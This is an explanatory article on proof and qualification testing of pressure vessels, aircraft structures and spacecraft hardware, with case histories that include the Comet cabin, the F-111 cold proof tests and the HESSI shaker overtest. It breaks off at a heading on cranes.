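A crack that starts to move in a brittle metal usually breaks the part, but in a tough, ductile metal it may tear forward a little and stop, because the metal's resistance to tearing increases as the crack advances. In a test on a ductile metal, the smallest flaws barely change and the largest cause failure. Flaws of intermediate size grow without breaking the part, which then goes into service with larger cracks than it had before the test.

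*Proof-Test-Based Life Prediction of High-Toughness Pressure Vessels* describes experiments on two steel pipes with long cracks through the wall, running around the circumference. One pipe failed during its water test, and the other passed but later failed under repeated tension. At low test pressures, the elastic crack-size formula made two unsafe errors. It underestimated the largest crack that could have survived the test and overestimated the remaining fatigue life.

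The researchers got accurate crack sizes by calculating when the uncracked metal would give way (plastic collapse). To do this, they had to measure the flow stress, the stress at which the metal stretches freely, on the steel itself.

The result was different at 2.4 times the operating pressure. The overload still tore the crack, but it also slowed the crack's later growth so much that the benefit outweighed the damage. An overload stretches the metal ahead of a crack, and when the load comes off, the surrounding metal squeezes the stretched region. The crack then has to grow through compressed metal, and it grows slowly. (Earlier proof loads had the same effect on the Comet test fuselage, which helped to mislead the airliner's makers about its life in service.)

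Few owners could use this result. A vessel with a working stress of two-thirds of its yield strength would be stressed to 1.6 times yield at that pressure. To stay below ASME's Division 2 limit of 95 per cent of yield, the vessel would need a working stress of less than 40 per cent of yield. Tests on two pipes are also weak grounds for applying a severe overload to anything else.

### Harm and benefit from the same overload

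A more moderate overload can also improve a vessel. A weld shrinks as it cools, which leaves some of the metal in tension even when the vessel is empty. The test pressure adds to this tension until the metal yields and stretches slightly. When the pressure comes off, less tension remains.

Baylac and Boucher describe a European research project that tried to use the benefit in simple, thin-walled vessels, which must last at least 500 full pressure cycles and whose makers inspect most of the welds only by eye. The researchers built 32 small vessels with deliberately incomplete welds, some missing half the wall thickness. They tested the vessels at up to 2.1 times the rated pressure and then cycled them. Such high ratios are possible because these vessels work at low stress. In one carbon steel, a test at 1.75 times the rated pressure produced a stress of only about 200 MPa, compared with a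 minimum yield strength of 265 MPa.

According to the project's calculations for a 6 mm wall of that steel, raising the test ratio from 1.4 to 1.75 would reduce the depth of the deepest flaw that could survive from 2.5 to 1.8 mm. The higher pressure also caused more metal to yield at the tip of the flaw, which improved the fatigue life. The researchers concluded that the test pressure should be as high as possible, but they made an exception for long flaws open to the surface and very close to the critical depth, which might not last 500 cycles. This exception is awkward because an owner who wants a guarantee has to assume that such a flaw is present.

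The same mechanism can work in reverse. If the test load compresses a region until it yields, the region is left in tension, which adds to any tension in service. Chell or a co-author knew of a notched bar that broke while engineers were removing a compressive load, because of tension left at the root of the notch. Straining the metal also uses up some of its ductility, and a severe load can turn a fairly harmless rounded flaw into a sharp crack.

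Chell and colleagues require both the damage and the benefit to be quantified, which is hard for a tough metal. They found no simple way to calculate how much toughness remains after a crack has torn, and they saw no alternative to measuring it. An owner who has neither measurements nor a good inspection after the test has little basis for calculating the equipment's life.

### The disc at Hinkley Point A

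A failure under test can damage far more than the part being tested. On 19 September 1969, operators at the Hinkley Point A nuclear power station in England disconnected a steam turbine from the grid for an overspeed test. The turbine normally ran at 3,000 revolutions per minute, and they planned to take it to about 3,600, but a disc in the low-pressure section broke at 3,200. The shaft fractured in five places, three discs came free, and large fragments flew across the machine hall. Nitta and Kobayashi's *Burst of Steam Turbine Rotor in Nuclear Power Plant* reports that seven operators were close by but nobody was hurt.

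The stress from rotation rises with the square of the speed, so the planned overload was 44 per cent and the disc broke at about 14 per cent. Investigators concluded that corrosion under stress had started a crack in the keyway, a slot that helped hold the disc on its shaft. The crack was only about 1.6 mm deep, but the slot concentrated the stress and slow cooling during manufacture had made the steel brittle.

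The turbine was therefore close to failing at its ordinary speed, and without the test it might have failed later while generating power. Investigators later found similar cracks in many of the other discs. This is a fair defence of running the test, but it doesn't justify having people nearby.

### Why a pass expires

The discs had passed magnetic, ultrasonic and tensile tests when they were new. The turbine then ran for 33,360 hours, and the investigators believed that the crack had formed and grown in that time. If so, even a more severe test of the new discs could not have revealed it.

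The US Federal Aviation Administration and NASA opposed pressure tests of ageing airliner fuselages partly because the tests would have to be repeated as cracks grew, according to *Evaluation of the concept of pressure proof testing fuselage structures*. They were mainly concerned about cracks growing from neighbouring rivet holes.

A passed test may also cover fewer cycles than the simple growth law predicts. Chell and colleagues report that fatigue cracks in brittle metals grow faster once the energy driving them exceeds about 60 per cent of the amount that would break the part. This energy rises with the square of the stress intensity, so the largest crack that could survive a 1.5 test starts service at 44 per cent of the breaking amount. After a 1.25 test it starts at 64 per cent, already in the faster range, so the 5,080 cycles calculated for the 1.25 test are too many.

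Sudden damage can invalidate a proof test result even if no flaw has grown gradually since the test. On 18 June 2025, SpaceX was loading propellant into Ship 36, a Starship upper stage, for an engine test when the vehicle exploded. It had passed a full cryogenic proof test on 27 April and a single-engine firing two days before the explosion, according to The Watchers' *Starship 36 explodes during static-fire test at SpaceX Starbase facility, Texas* (2025). The day after the explosion, Elon Musk, the company's founder, wrote that preliminary data suggested that a nitrogen vessel in the payload bay had "failed below its proof pressure". He added that, if so, it was the first such failure of this design, according to CBS News' *SpaceX Starship upper stage explodes during countdown to engine test firing* (2025).

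The vessel was a composite overwrapped pressure vessel, a tank wrapped in carbon fibre, which carries much of the load. A knock can break fibres inside the wrapping and leave little mark on the surface. The crack-size formula for metals does not apply to such damage.

SpaceX published its findings in August, as Dinner (2025) reported in *SpaceX completes investigation into recent Starship failures*. The company's account, reproduced in *SpaceX Starship Flight 10*, gives the most probable cause as "undetectable or under screened damage" to the vessel. The account is compatible with Musk's comparison with the proof pressure but does not repeat it, and it does not say when the damage occurred. If this vessel had held its proof pressure, it must have lost strength during that test or afterwards. The April test of the whole vehicle does not show that it had, because a crew can pass a vehicle without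 taking every pressure vessel inside it to its own proof pressure.

SpaceX's remedies address several of these possibilities. The company added external covers that protect the vessels during assembly and show when they may have been damaged, and it developed a new way to inspect for internal damage. It also lowered the operating pressure, which raises the proof ratio of vessels that have already passed without another overload. It added proof tests before crews load reactive propellants, so there is less chance of damage between a vessel's last test and the point when its failure would cause an explosion.

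## Load tests on aircraft structures

Aircraft makers can't add margin as easily as makers of pressure vessels can, because every kilogram of extra structure displaces fuel or passengers. The margin they have to demonstrate is therefore narrow, and they usually demonstrate it on one airframe that will never fly.

American rules for large airliners define the limit load as the largest load the aircraft is expected to meet in service, and the ultimate load as 1.5 times that. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the structure must carry any load up to the limit without harmful permanent deformation or bending that interferes with safe operation. A wing that jammed its ailerons at limit load would fail the requirement even if it sprang back afterwards. At ultimate load the wing may bend permanently, but it must hold for at least three seconds. Pressure tests hold the load much longer,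 but a severe gust lasts only seconds.

An ultimate load test has a proof ratio of 1.5, in the terms used for pressure vessels. It is a qualification test, though, because it may leave the airframe bent and unusable.

A manufacturer may rely on calculation instead of testing only for types of structure on which experience has shown the method to be reliable. It must test other structures to loads high enough to confirm how they behave. A wing whose tip has risen several metres carries its load differently from an unbent one, so the Code of Federal Regulations requires manufacturers who rely on analysis at ultimate load to show that the effects of bending are insignificant or that their method accounts for them.

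The US military is more reluctant to drop the full-scale ultimate load test. Its requirements, as reproduced by emilspec, call doing so "generally unacceptable". The buyer can approve an exception if, for example, the structure and its loads are essentially the same as those of an aircraft already tested at full scale, or if the maker has tested the complete wing, fuselage or tail separately.

### Loading a whole airframe

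Lift acts over the whole surface of a wing in flight. Engineers imitate it in the laboratory with hydraulic jacks, which push or pull on the wing through pads and a system of levers that divides each jack's force among many points. *A Record of the Australian Mirage Wing Fatigue Test* (2004) describes a test in the 1970s in which Australian engineers mounted a Mirage fighter's wing on a rig that took the place of the fuselage and loaded it with 12 servo-controlled hydraulic jacks, eight of them pushing upwards. A complete airliner needs many more jacks, and those near the wingtips must apply force accurately while the tip moves several metres.

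Engineers raise the load in steps and compare the strain gauge readings with their calculations. They normally go to limit load first, unload, and check that the structure has returned to its original shape. Each test covers only one combination of loads, such as a hard pull-up with the cabin under pressure, and the structure may have a different weak point under another combination. The A-10 attack aircraft went through 79 static test conditions, and the engineers left the four they planned to take to failure until last.

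### The 777, the A380 and the 777X

Three airliner tests ended close to the required 150 per cent of limit load.

| Aircraft | Test | Load at failure, as a share of limit load | As a share of ultimate load | What broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 777 | January 1995 | 154 per cent | 103 per cent | Both wings |
| Airbus A380 | February 2006 | 145 per cent | 97 per cent | Wing, between the engines |
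| Boeing 777X | September 2019 | about 148 per cent | 99 per cent | Fuselage, behind the wing |

Boeing deliberately loaded a 777 airframe until its wings broke. Both wings failed almost together, when the wingtips had risen about 24 feet (7.3 metres). The test showed that the wing met the requirement to withstand 150 per cent of limit load, and that it was not much stronger than it had to be. A wing that held until 180 per cent would also have passed, but every 777 would then have carried unnecessary metal throughout its service life.

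The A380's wing broke about 3 per cent below ultimate load. Airbus described this as evidence that its computer model was accurate, which is largely right. If Airbus and Boeing both aimed for exactly 150 per cent of limit load, Boeing's calculation was off by nearly as much, but its wing broke above the target. A designer who wants no surplus weight has to aim close to ultimate load, where a small error can make the difference between passing and failing.

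Airbus engineers used the measurements from the test to correct the model, designed local reinforcements weighing about 30 kilograms, and calculated that the strengthened wing would reach 150 per cent. They did not build another wing and test it to failure. The European and American authorities certified the aircraft that December. The evidence for the last few per cent of strength was therefore a calculation, which the engineers had checked against a real wing almost up to the required load. This extrapolation was much shorter than the one a bridge engineer makes from a diagnostic test.

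During a load test of the 777X, the fuselage skin tore behind the wing while engineers were bending the wings upwards with the cabin pressurized. Boeing said that it did not expect a significant effect on the design. The test showed a local error in the calculations for the fuselage. It gave only a lower bound on the strength of the new composite wing, which was still intact when the fuselage tore.

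All three aircraft came within a few per cent of the target, so the makers could evidently predict very well how strong a new structure would be under a single large load. They needed other tests to find out how it would withstand thousands of smaller loads.

### The Comet's test fuselage

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered passenger service in May 1952. It cruised at about twice the height of other airliners, so the pressure difference between the cabin and the outside air was unusually high, at 8.25 pounds per square inch (0.57 bar). According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), British rules required a cabin to hold 1.33 times its working pressure without permanent deformation and to have a design strength of twice that pressure. De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin for 2.5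 times its working pressure and tested it to 2 times.

The company went beyond the rules because it wanted more protection against the failure of a window or door, and because it believed that a cabin undamaged by twice its working pressure would never fail from repeated flights at the working pressure. The Air Registration Board, which set the technical requirements, shared this belief, which extended the usual inference from a proof test to a smaller load applied thousands of times.

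De Havilland tested the front 26 feet (8 metres) of a Comet cabin. It raised the specimen above working pressure about 30 times, up to twice that pressure, and then pressurised it about 2,000 times to slightly over working pressure. By 1953 engineers had begun to worry about fatigue in pressure cabins, so the company put the same specimen through about 16,000 more cycles. It failed that September, after about 18,000 cycles in all, when the skin cracked at the corner of a window. The result looked like ample proof of safety, because no Comet had then made more than about 800 pressurised flights and the company wanted a life of 10,000.

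On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The committee that reviewed the fleet thought fire was the most likely cause, and de Havilland's designers still believed the 18,000 test cycles removed any doubt about cabin fatigue. Flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April a second Comet crashed near Naples with 21 people on board.

The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre, then took a Comet out of service, put it in a tank of water and repeatedly applied the loads of a flight, bending the wings as well as pressurising the cabin. The cabin failed after 3,060 flights, 1,230 of them real and the rest simulated in the tank. The failure again started at the corner of a window opening.

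| Comet cabin | Highest earlier pressure, relative to working pressure | Pressurised flights or cycles at failure |
|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's front section | 2 | about 18,000 |
| Aircraft tested in the tank | 1.33 | 3,060 |
| Aircraft lost near Elba | 1.33 | 1,290 |
| Aircraft lost near Naples | 1.33 | 900 |

(Almost nothing of the Naples aircraft could be salvaged, so the inquiry found only that fatigue was a possible cause there.)

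Strain gauges on the tank aircraft gave an estimated stress of 43,000 pounds per square inch at the edge of a window corner under working pressure. De Havilland had calculated an average of 28,000 over two or three inches of skin. The company doubted the higher figure with good reason, because it implied a stress of 86,000 at twice the working pressure, about 30 per cent more than the alloy could bear, yet the test section had held that pressure.

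The inquiry's expert assessors resolved the paradox. Aluminium alloy is ductile, so when the metal at the corner reached its elastic limit, it stretched permanently instead of breaking, and the surrounding skin took more of the load. When the pressure was released, the rest of the skin returned to its original size and squeezed the corner, which was now slightly too large to fit.

A simplified calculation shows the size of this effect. *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) lists the minimum strength of the skin alloy before it stretches appreciably as equivalent to about 45,000 pounds per square inch. Suppose that the corner stretches at this stress without getting stronger. At twice the working pressure, it carries 45,000 instead of the 86,000 it would carry if it stayed elastic. As the pressure falls, the metal behaves elastically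 again and the stress drops by the full 86,000, leaving the corner with 41,000 of compression. When the cabin next reaches working pressure, the stress rises by 43,000, to a tension of only 2,000.

The stress at the corner of a new cabin would go from zero to 43,000 on every flight. In the preloaded cabin it would change by the same amount, but nearly all of that range would be in compression, which holds a crack shut. Real metal hardens as it stretches, so the actual reduction in tension was smaller. Even so, the severe test, by stretching the metal too slightly for anyone to see, had improved the places where the production aircraft were weakest, and the fatigue test that followed measured the life of the improved cabin.

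R. H. T. Harper, a de Havilland engineer, told the inquiry that he had known of this possibility but had considered the 18,000 cycles so far above what any aircraft had flown that some artificial gain in life would not matter. The inquiry thought this reasonable given what engineers knew at the time. But without a measurement of the gain, nobody could say how many of the 18,000 cycles to subtract.

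The overload may not explain the whole difference. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report calls it at least a partial explanation and says there can be no direct proof. De Havilland had closed the open end of its test section with a stiff bulkhead close to the critical windows, which may have changed the stress around them. Fatigue lives also vary widely. Experience suggested that the lives of cabins built to the same drawings could differ by a factor of at least nine, and the tested section lasted only six times as long as the tank aircraft. However, it lasted 14 times as long as the Elba aircraft, which is harder to attribute to chance.

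Service also wears out a cabin faster than a simplified test does. Atkinson and his co-authors later tested another Comet fuselage under pressure alone, without the wing loads used in the earlier tank test. The first crack appeared at 5,248 cycles. The first failure came after roughly twice as many cycles as in the tank aircraft, and cracks grew about a quarter as fast. By the time the engineers could see a crack, typically when it was a quarter of an inch long, about 90 per cent of its life had gone, even though they were inspecting bare metal where they expected cracks.

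Both of the lost aircraft had also passed ordinary proof tests at 1.33 times working pressure. The Elba aircraft passed in November 1953 and flew for another 474 hours. The Naples aircraft passed less than eight weeks before it was lost. The tests may have correctly shown that no crack was yet large enough to burst the cabin at that pressure, but they could not guarantee a useful life afterwards, because nobody had calculated how quickly a smaller crack would grow.

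Before the inquiry's hearings ended, the Air Registration Board was already planning to require at least two airframes of each new type for testing, one for static strength and one for fatigue. The fatigue specimen would then not have been through the overload. This did not address high loads applied during the fatigue test itself. In a 1962 test of a US Air Force wing, engineers applied 90 per cent of limit load every 200 simulated flights to leave marks on the crack surfaces that would help them trace the growth later. According to the National Academies' *Aging of U.S. Air Force Aircraft* (1997), these loads slowed the cracks and artificially prolonged the wing's life. Although they were below limit load, they were high enough above the surrounding loads to have this effect. Engineers left them out of a second test in 1972, and more cracks appeared.

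### Cold proof tests on the F-111

The US Air Force had accepted the B-47 bomber on the basis of a static test in 1950. In March and April 1958 it lost four of them to fatigue, two after fewer than 1,300 flying hours (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016, *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity*). The Air Force responded with a permanent programme to test and monitor the strength of its aircraft, including full-scale fatigue tests. The results of such tests still represent a typical airframe, and an individual aircraft may have a flaw that the tested one did not.

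The F-111 was a fighter-bomber whose wings swung back for high speed. Each wing was attached by a single pivot, and the fittings there were made of D6AC, a very strong steel in which even a small crack could be dangerous. In December 1969, an F-111 that had flown for only 105 hours lost a wing in flight. Tiffany, Gallagher and Babish (2010), in *Threats to Aircraft Structural Safety*, attribute the failure to a flaw left by the forging of the fitting and a fatigue crack that grew from it. The flaw was there when the aircraft was new, but inspectors had missed it.

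The Air Force turned to proof tests because, according to AFGROW, the available inspection methods could not reliably find even cracks that were nearly large enough to cause failure. General Dynamics, the maker, tested each production aircraft, and the Air Force repeated the test during service, every 1,000 flying hours according to AFGROW. The crew chilled the complete aircraft to −40°F (−40°C) and bent its wings with jacks, upwards as in a turn or pull-up at 7.33 g and downwards as in a manoeuvre at −2.4 g. These loads were about the highest for which the aircraft was designed, so the proof ratio was close to 1.

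At room temperature, a test at that ratio would have guaranteed almost no life under limit load. The margin came from the cold, which made the steel less tough. If the cold reduced the toughness by an eighth, as in AFGROW's example of a crack beside a hole, the test was equivalent to one at about 1.14 times limit load on a warm aircraft. The crew could have got the same guarantee by applying the higher load in a warm hangar, but that would have strained uncracked parts of the structure. Most flights also stayed well below limit load, which gave a surviving crack more room to grow.

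The purpose of chilling and bending every aircraft was to find the few with dangerous cracks, and each pass was good only until the next test was due. These were not certification tests. A static test on one airframe was used to determine whether the design could carry its ultimate load, and the loads in the cold test were far below 1.5 times limit load. If an aircraft broke, the test had succeeded in finding a dangerous crack, but the aircraft was lost. The Aviation Safety Network's *Wikibase Occurrence # 217639*, an entry based on unofficial sources, records that the box joining the wings of an EF-111A broke during a cold proof test in California in December 1991. Nobody was on board, and the aircraft was written off. The same failure in flight might have killed the crew, although the break alone does not show that the part would have failed in flight before the next test.

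The Air Force adapted the method to find other flaws. AFGROW lists a test that checked B-52D wings at ordinary temperature for cracks from service in south-east Asia. It also lists a test that held the main landing-gear cylinders of C-141 transports under a steady load for 500 hours. Hydrogen had entered the metal during refurbishment, and hydrogen cracks take time to form, so a brief overload could have missed them.

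Australia was still investing in cold proof testing decades later, when its air force wanted to fly its F-111s until 2020. FlightGlobal's *F-111 load testing* reported that Lockheed Martin was to build a $15 million cold test facility there. By then engineers also knew that the test put severe strain on sound aircraft. Watters's *Strain Surveys of Fuel Flow Vent Hole Number 13* describes an Australian study of two places in the wing pivot fitting, a vent hole and the end of a stiffener, where the cold proof load made the steel yield extensively. Fatigue cracks had appeared at both places in service.

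Both points are in the upper part of the fitting, which is in compression when the wing bends upwards. The overload therefore left the metal there in tension, which helps cracks start and grow. This was the opposite of the effect at the Comet's window corners. The test screened the F-111 for existing cracks but probably encouraged new ones at these two points, and maintenance crews had to grind out the cracks they found and reshape the surrounding metal.

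## Testing spacecraft and launch hardware

The US Air Force put every F-111 through a severe test, which probably started new cracks in some of them. Spacecraft makers also worry that testing will damage their hardware, and they can't bring most satellites back for repair. They usually test one unit severely and never fly it, then run gentler tests on the units that will fly.

The first of these is the qualification unit, which is meant to show that the design has margin. Juranek, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Considerations for Proliferated Space Vehicle Qualification*, expect that margin to cover test equipment tolerances and differences between units. It also has to cover repeated testing, because a flight unit that fails its test and is then repaired and retested has been stressed twice before launch.

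Every flight unit then gets an acceptance test to find faulty workmanship. Shaking reveals bad solder joints and loose or missing fasteners, according to NASA Goddard Space Flight Center's *General Environmental Verification Standard (GEVS) for GSFC Flight Programs and Projects* (2021). Such faults often show up only under more stress than the mission will bring, so an acceptance test can be harsher than flight but still milder than qualification.

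Engineers need to qualify the design and also test each flight unit. A unit built to a strong design can still have a loose bolt, and passing a flight unit shows little about how far the design is from failing. Mobility Engineering's *Evaluation and Test Requirements for Liquid Rocket Engines* describes the same practice for rocket engines, whose makers qualify the design once and then fire each flight engine on a test stand.

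A programme that can't afford a separate unit for qualification testing runs those tests on the unit it will fly. Goddard calls this protoflight testing and treats it as the normal case. The tests use the qualification level but last only as long as an acceptance test.

### Decibels

Engineers state vibration margins in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale for ratios. A launch shakes a spacecraft at many frequencies at once, so a test specification gives the vibration power at each frequency. Power rises with the square of acceleration, and the margin can be worked out from either:

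dB = 10 log₁₀(power ratio) = 20 log₁₀(acceleration ratio)

Adding 3 dB doubles the power and multiplies the root-mean-square acceleration, a kind of average over the test, by 1.41. Adding 6 dB quadruples the power and doubles the acceleration. If the acceptance level for an electronic box is 10 g, its qualification level is 14.1 g with a 3 dB margin and 20 g with a 6 dB margin. The proof ratios relative to the acceptance test are therefore 1.41 and 2.

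Qualification tests also usually last longer than acceptance tests. If fatigue damage grows with the fourth power of the stress, two minutes at +3 dB do as much damage as eight minutes at the acceptance level, and three minutes at +6 dB do as much as 48. With a one-minute acceptance test, even the milder of these qualification tests covers the fatigue damage from several retests and a launch.

### Levels and durations

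The US Space Force's standard, SSC-S-016, is meant to be adapted to each programme. It replaced SMC-S-016, with no change in content, when the issuing office changed its name. Welch (2026), in *Introduction & Application of SSC-S-016*, expects a revision soon, with generally less severe requirements. The standard from ECSS (2012), which writes common rules for European space projects, likewise sets separate levels and durations for qualification, protoflight and acceptance.

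The temperature figures in the table come from Welch's comparison of the Space Force and Goddard standards. The other rows give the range of common American practice for spacecraft, because exact margins vary between standards and programmes.

| Test | Qualification unit | Protoflight unit | Later flight units (acceptance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, electronic units, Space Force | −34 to +71°C, 27 cycles | −29 to +66°C, 20 cycles | −24 to +61°C, 14 cycles |
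| Temperature, electronic units, Goddard | 10°C beyond predictions, 8 cycles | 10°C beyond predictions, 8 cycles | 5°C beyond predictions, 8 cycles |
| Random vibration | 3 to 6 dB above expected maximum, 2 to 3 minutes per axis | 3 dB above, 1 to 2 minutes per axis | Expected maximum, 1 minute per axis |
| Static load | 1.25 times limit load, or 1.4 with a crew | 1.2 to 1.25 times | 1.0 to 1.1 times, where required |
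| Pressure | Proof test, then a burst test at 1.5 times operating pressure or more | Proof test at 1.25 to 1.5 times | Proof test at 1.25 to 1.5 times |

The Space Force calls its version of the middle column protoqualification and sets the temperatures halfway between those in the other two columns. The Space Force requires a static proof load on flight units only for composite or bonded structures, whose strength depends heavily on workmanship. A programme with only one tank can't burst it in a test, because that tank has to fly, so the programme has to calculate the tank's strength above the proof pressure.

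The Space Force's temperature margins have two parts. Designers predict how hot and cold each unit will get and add 11°C in both directions, because over three decades about 95 per cent of temperatures measured in flight have been within 11°C of the predictions. If the resulting range is narrower than the default of −24 to +61°C, the default applies. Qualification adds another 10°C at each end, which is a convention, like the test ratios for pressure vessels. According to Welch, it came from a general agreement among contractors about how much more they could stress the hardware without damaging it or greatly shortening its life.

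The evidence for the number of cycles is better. Welch cites two studies covering about 2,500 units, in which half of the failures appeared in the first cycle. Effectiveness reached roughly 85 per cent after eight cycles and 95 per cent after 14. Presumably these percentages exclude faults that temperature doesn't affect, since no number of cycles would reveal them.

A unit that can't tolerate the full range gets more cycles instead. The Space Force treats two tests as equivalent if they have the same value of

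N × ΔT^1.4

where N is the number of cycles and ΔT is the temperature range. A unit limited to a 60°C range would need about 23 cycles to match 14 cycles over 85°C.

The two American standards differ widely under the same formula. For a box expected to stay between 0 and 40°C, a Goddard acceptance test runs eight cycles over a range of 50°C. The Space Force test runs 14 cycles over 85°C, which works out to about 3.7 times the exposure. Welch defends the longer test by arguing that a fault costs ten times as much to correct once the box is inside the satellite. That argument is strongest for boxes with many solder joints and weaker for simple mechanisms, for which the Space Force requires only one acceptance cycle.

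### One satellite or forty

A programme that needs one satellite containing 20 electronic boxes will almost certainly choose protoflight testing, because a full qualification unit would roughly double the hardware cost. This gives the programme less evidence about the design, since it learns only that the flight unit survived one short test at the higher level. The test also uses up more of the flight unit's fatigue life before launch than a milder test would, and the programme has no other unit if this one breaks.

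To reduce that risk, Goddard allows a programme to put a spare box through the protoflight test and give the flight box only the acceptance test. Engineers can also test the bare structure before installing the expensive instruments. For NASA's STEREO mission, which had two spacecraft stacked on one rocket, engineers loaded the structure to 1.25 times the predicted launch loads and then gave the stack a protoflight vibration test (Betenbaugh and Tanzman, 2009).

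In a programme of forty satellites, a dedicated qualification unit adds only a fortieth to the hardware cost. The programme could still save that money by treating the first satellite as protoflight and giving the other 39 acceptance tests. Retests are the main argument against this.

In one of the studies Welch cites, 6.7 per cent of units failed in their first thermal cycle. At that rate, the single satellite would have one or two such failures among its 20 boxes, and the fleet of forty would have more than 50 among its 800. If each repaired box then repeated the whole acceptance test, it could go through up to 28 cycles in all. By the formula above, a qualification test is equivalent to 36 acceptance cycles, which is enough to demonstrate that the design can withstand this. A protoqualification test is equivalent to only 23, so a fleet that relied on it would be flying boxes that had been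 through more thermal stress than the design had been shown to withstand.

A long production run can also justify shorter acceptance tests. *Tailoring of SMC-S-016* (Welch and McCarthy, 2020) allows 10 thermal cycles instead of 14 for electronic units with a proven record. For one type of box in the fleet of forty, qualification plus full acceptance tests would take 587 cycles. If the reduction applied to the last 30 boxes, the total would fall to 467.

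For constellations of hundreds of satellites, Juranek and colleagues propose testing only a sample of the satellites once production is steady. The maker would spend more on qualification, on designs that are easy to build and on control of the manufacturing process, and would launch a few early satellites to find design faults in orbit. They fear that testing and repairing every satellite in the traditional way would cause large delays and cost overruns.

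Sampling can reveal a faulty process, such as an oven set to the wrong temperature, although a maker who tests every fifth satellite may build four bad ones first. It is much worse at finding an isolated mistake, because the affected satellite has a four in five chance of not being tested. An operator with hundreds of satellites may be able to tolerate missed mistakes, since the service can continue when a few satellites fail. Juranek and colleagues support their proposal with conceptual diagrams of cost and risk, not failure records from a constellation, so makers still have to use judgement in deciding how far they can safely cut the tests.

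### The HESSI overtest

The High Energy Solar Spectroscopic Imager (HESSI) was a small NASA spacecraft for studying solar flares, due for launch in July 2000. On 21 March engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California mounted the flight spacecraft itself on a shaker for its structural qualification test.

The test was a sine burst, a few slow cycles of shaking that push the whole spacecraft back and forth almost as a rigid body. It replaces a steady pull or a spin in a centrifuge. The team planned six bursts at a quarter of the full level (−12 dB, or about 1.9 g), then one at half level, and then the full burst at 7.5 g. On the first burst the spacecraft received about 21 g, eleven times the intended acceleration and nearly three times the full test level.

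In *Results of the HESSI Test Mishap Investigation*, Worth and Phillips trace the error to a broken bearing in the shaker. The spacecraft sat on a metal table that was supposed to slide on a film of oil over a block of granite. The broken bearing let the shaker tilt, and part of the table rubbed on the granite and stuck.

Before a burst, the control computer sends a weak signal through the shaker, then calculates how hard to push from the table's response. This time the table was stuck and the signal was too weak to free it, so the computer calculated a far larger push than the table needed once it came loose. The mission manager, who was standing ten feet away, recalls in *Fixing What's Broken* that the burst lasted 200 milliseconds and that nobody could adjust or halt it. The damage could have been worse if the shaker's heavy body had not slid on its rubber mounts and absorbed part of the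 push.

The overtest damaged the structure and severely damaged three of the four solar arrays, according to NASA's *Board Finds Cause of HESSI Mishap* (2000). NASA had budgeted $40 million to develop the spacecraft. Worth and Phillips found that HESSI had enough strength for the intended 7.5 g, and that the ring supporting its imager had failed about where the calculations predicted. The accident had in effect tested the design well past its limit, but it had damaged the only spacecraft.

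There had been a warning sign earlier in the day, when observers noticed that low-level random tests were loud at first and then grew quieter as the computer corrected itself. Data from the check signal would also have shown a problem, but the test team didn't know they could see it before the burst. Nobody had scheduled regular inspections of the shaker or tried the burst on an empty table. Starting at a quarter of the full level was a sensible precaution, but it protected the spacecraft only if the shaker delivered the level the team requested.

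HESSI's builders repaired it, and it reached orbit in February 2002. The contents page of the *HESSI Vibration Test Plan* (Pratt, 2000), written for the repaired spacecraft, lists random vibration and shock tests but no sine burst test. The NASA Engineering and Safety Center later advised against sine burst testing of complete flight units in *Best Practices for Use of Sine Burst Testing*. It prefers to use test structures with dummy weights in place of the instruments, and recommends a separate system to stop an overtest.

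### Breaking a rocket tank on purpose

NASA tested the strength of the liquid hydrogen tank for its Moon rocket, the Space Launch System, on a second tank that was structurally identical to the flight tank. Engineers first ran 37 tests that simulated the stresses of liftoff and flight, and these qualified the design, according to SpaceDaily's *NASA will push exploration rocket test hardware beyond its limits* (2019).

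On 5 December 2019, engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama went on to destroy the tank. They pressurised it with nitrogen gas and used hydraulic pistons to push and pull on it, raising the load over five hours. The wall buckled and then ruptured at more than 260 per cent of the expected flight load. NASA reported that the buckling began where Boeing's analysts had predicted and within 3 per cent of their calculated load.

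The accuracy of the prediction is more useful than the 260 per cent figure, which applies to one tank under one combination of loads, because engineers can use a well-tested model to calculate the strength under other combinations. The high figure also means that the tank may have had more metal than it needed. Boeing's 777 wing broke at 154 per cent of limit load, and a wing with the tank's margin would have been far too heavy. NASA noted that the results could help designers make later tanks lighter and let the rocket carry more cargo.

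A lighter tank would be a new design, however. Its makers could check their calculations against the 2019 result, but the thinner wall would not have been tested to 260 per cent, or even to its required load.

### When the qualified unit no longer stands for the flown one

A qualification test counts for a flight unit only if the tested unit matches it in everything that affects strength. Welch and McCarthy set strict conditions for using the record of earlier electronic units to shorten the tests on a new one. The same manufacturer must have built the old and new units in the same facility, with identical tools, processes and quality checks, and workers trained to the same level. Production must not have paused long enough to affect continuity.

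By these conditions, moving production to another supplier breaks the link between two units even if the drawings stay the same. A long pause on the original production line can also break it, since the skilled workers may have left. Juranek and colleagues describe traditional satellite manufacture as a craft that depends on what the workers know. A written specification won't preserve all of that knowledge, so the link is weakest for the small batches of costly satellites that the traditional standards were written for.

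Welch and McCarthy generally accept replacing a part or material with one of equal reliability. They are much stricter about adding or removing parts, especially moving parts, glass, ceramics, crystals, magnetic devices and power equipment. After such a change, the maker gets no reduction in testing without a technical case that the units are still similar. If a change is large enough to require a new qualification test, the old record can't be used to shorten that test.

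The maker's failure record also has to support the claim. Welch and McCarthy require failure rates that are consistently low or have fallen far enough, and they rule out any reduction if failures are increasing. They count failures found later, in the assembled satellite or in flight, because the unit tests may have missed the faults. Goddard applies similar reasoning to spares. When a unit fails, engineers must consider that every other unit of the same design may have the same fault, including the spare meant to replace it. If they redesign the unit, they should repeat any earlier test whose result the change could affect.

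A flight unit can also change after its acceptance test. The nitrogen vessel in SpaceX's Ship 36, for example, may have been damaged during handling after its test. Even if a unit hasn't changed, its qualification may no longer be sufficient if its service loads rise. Welch and McCarthy accept earlier units as evidence only if those units experienced conditions at least as severe as the new unit will face, for at least as long. A satellite moved to a rocket that vibrates more may therefore need another qualification test, even if none of its parts have changed.

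## Load tests on cranes and lifting gear

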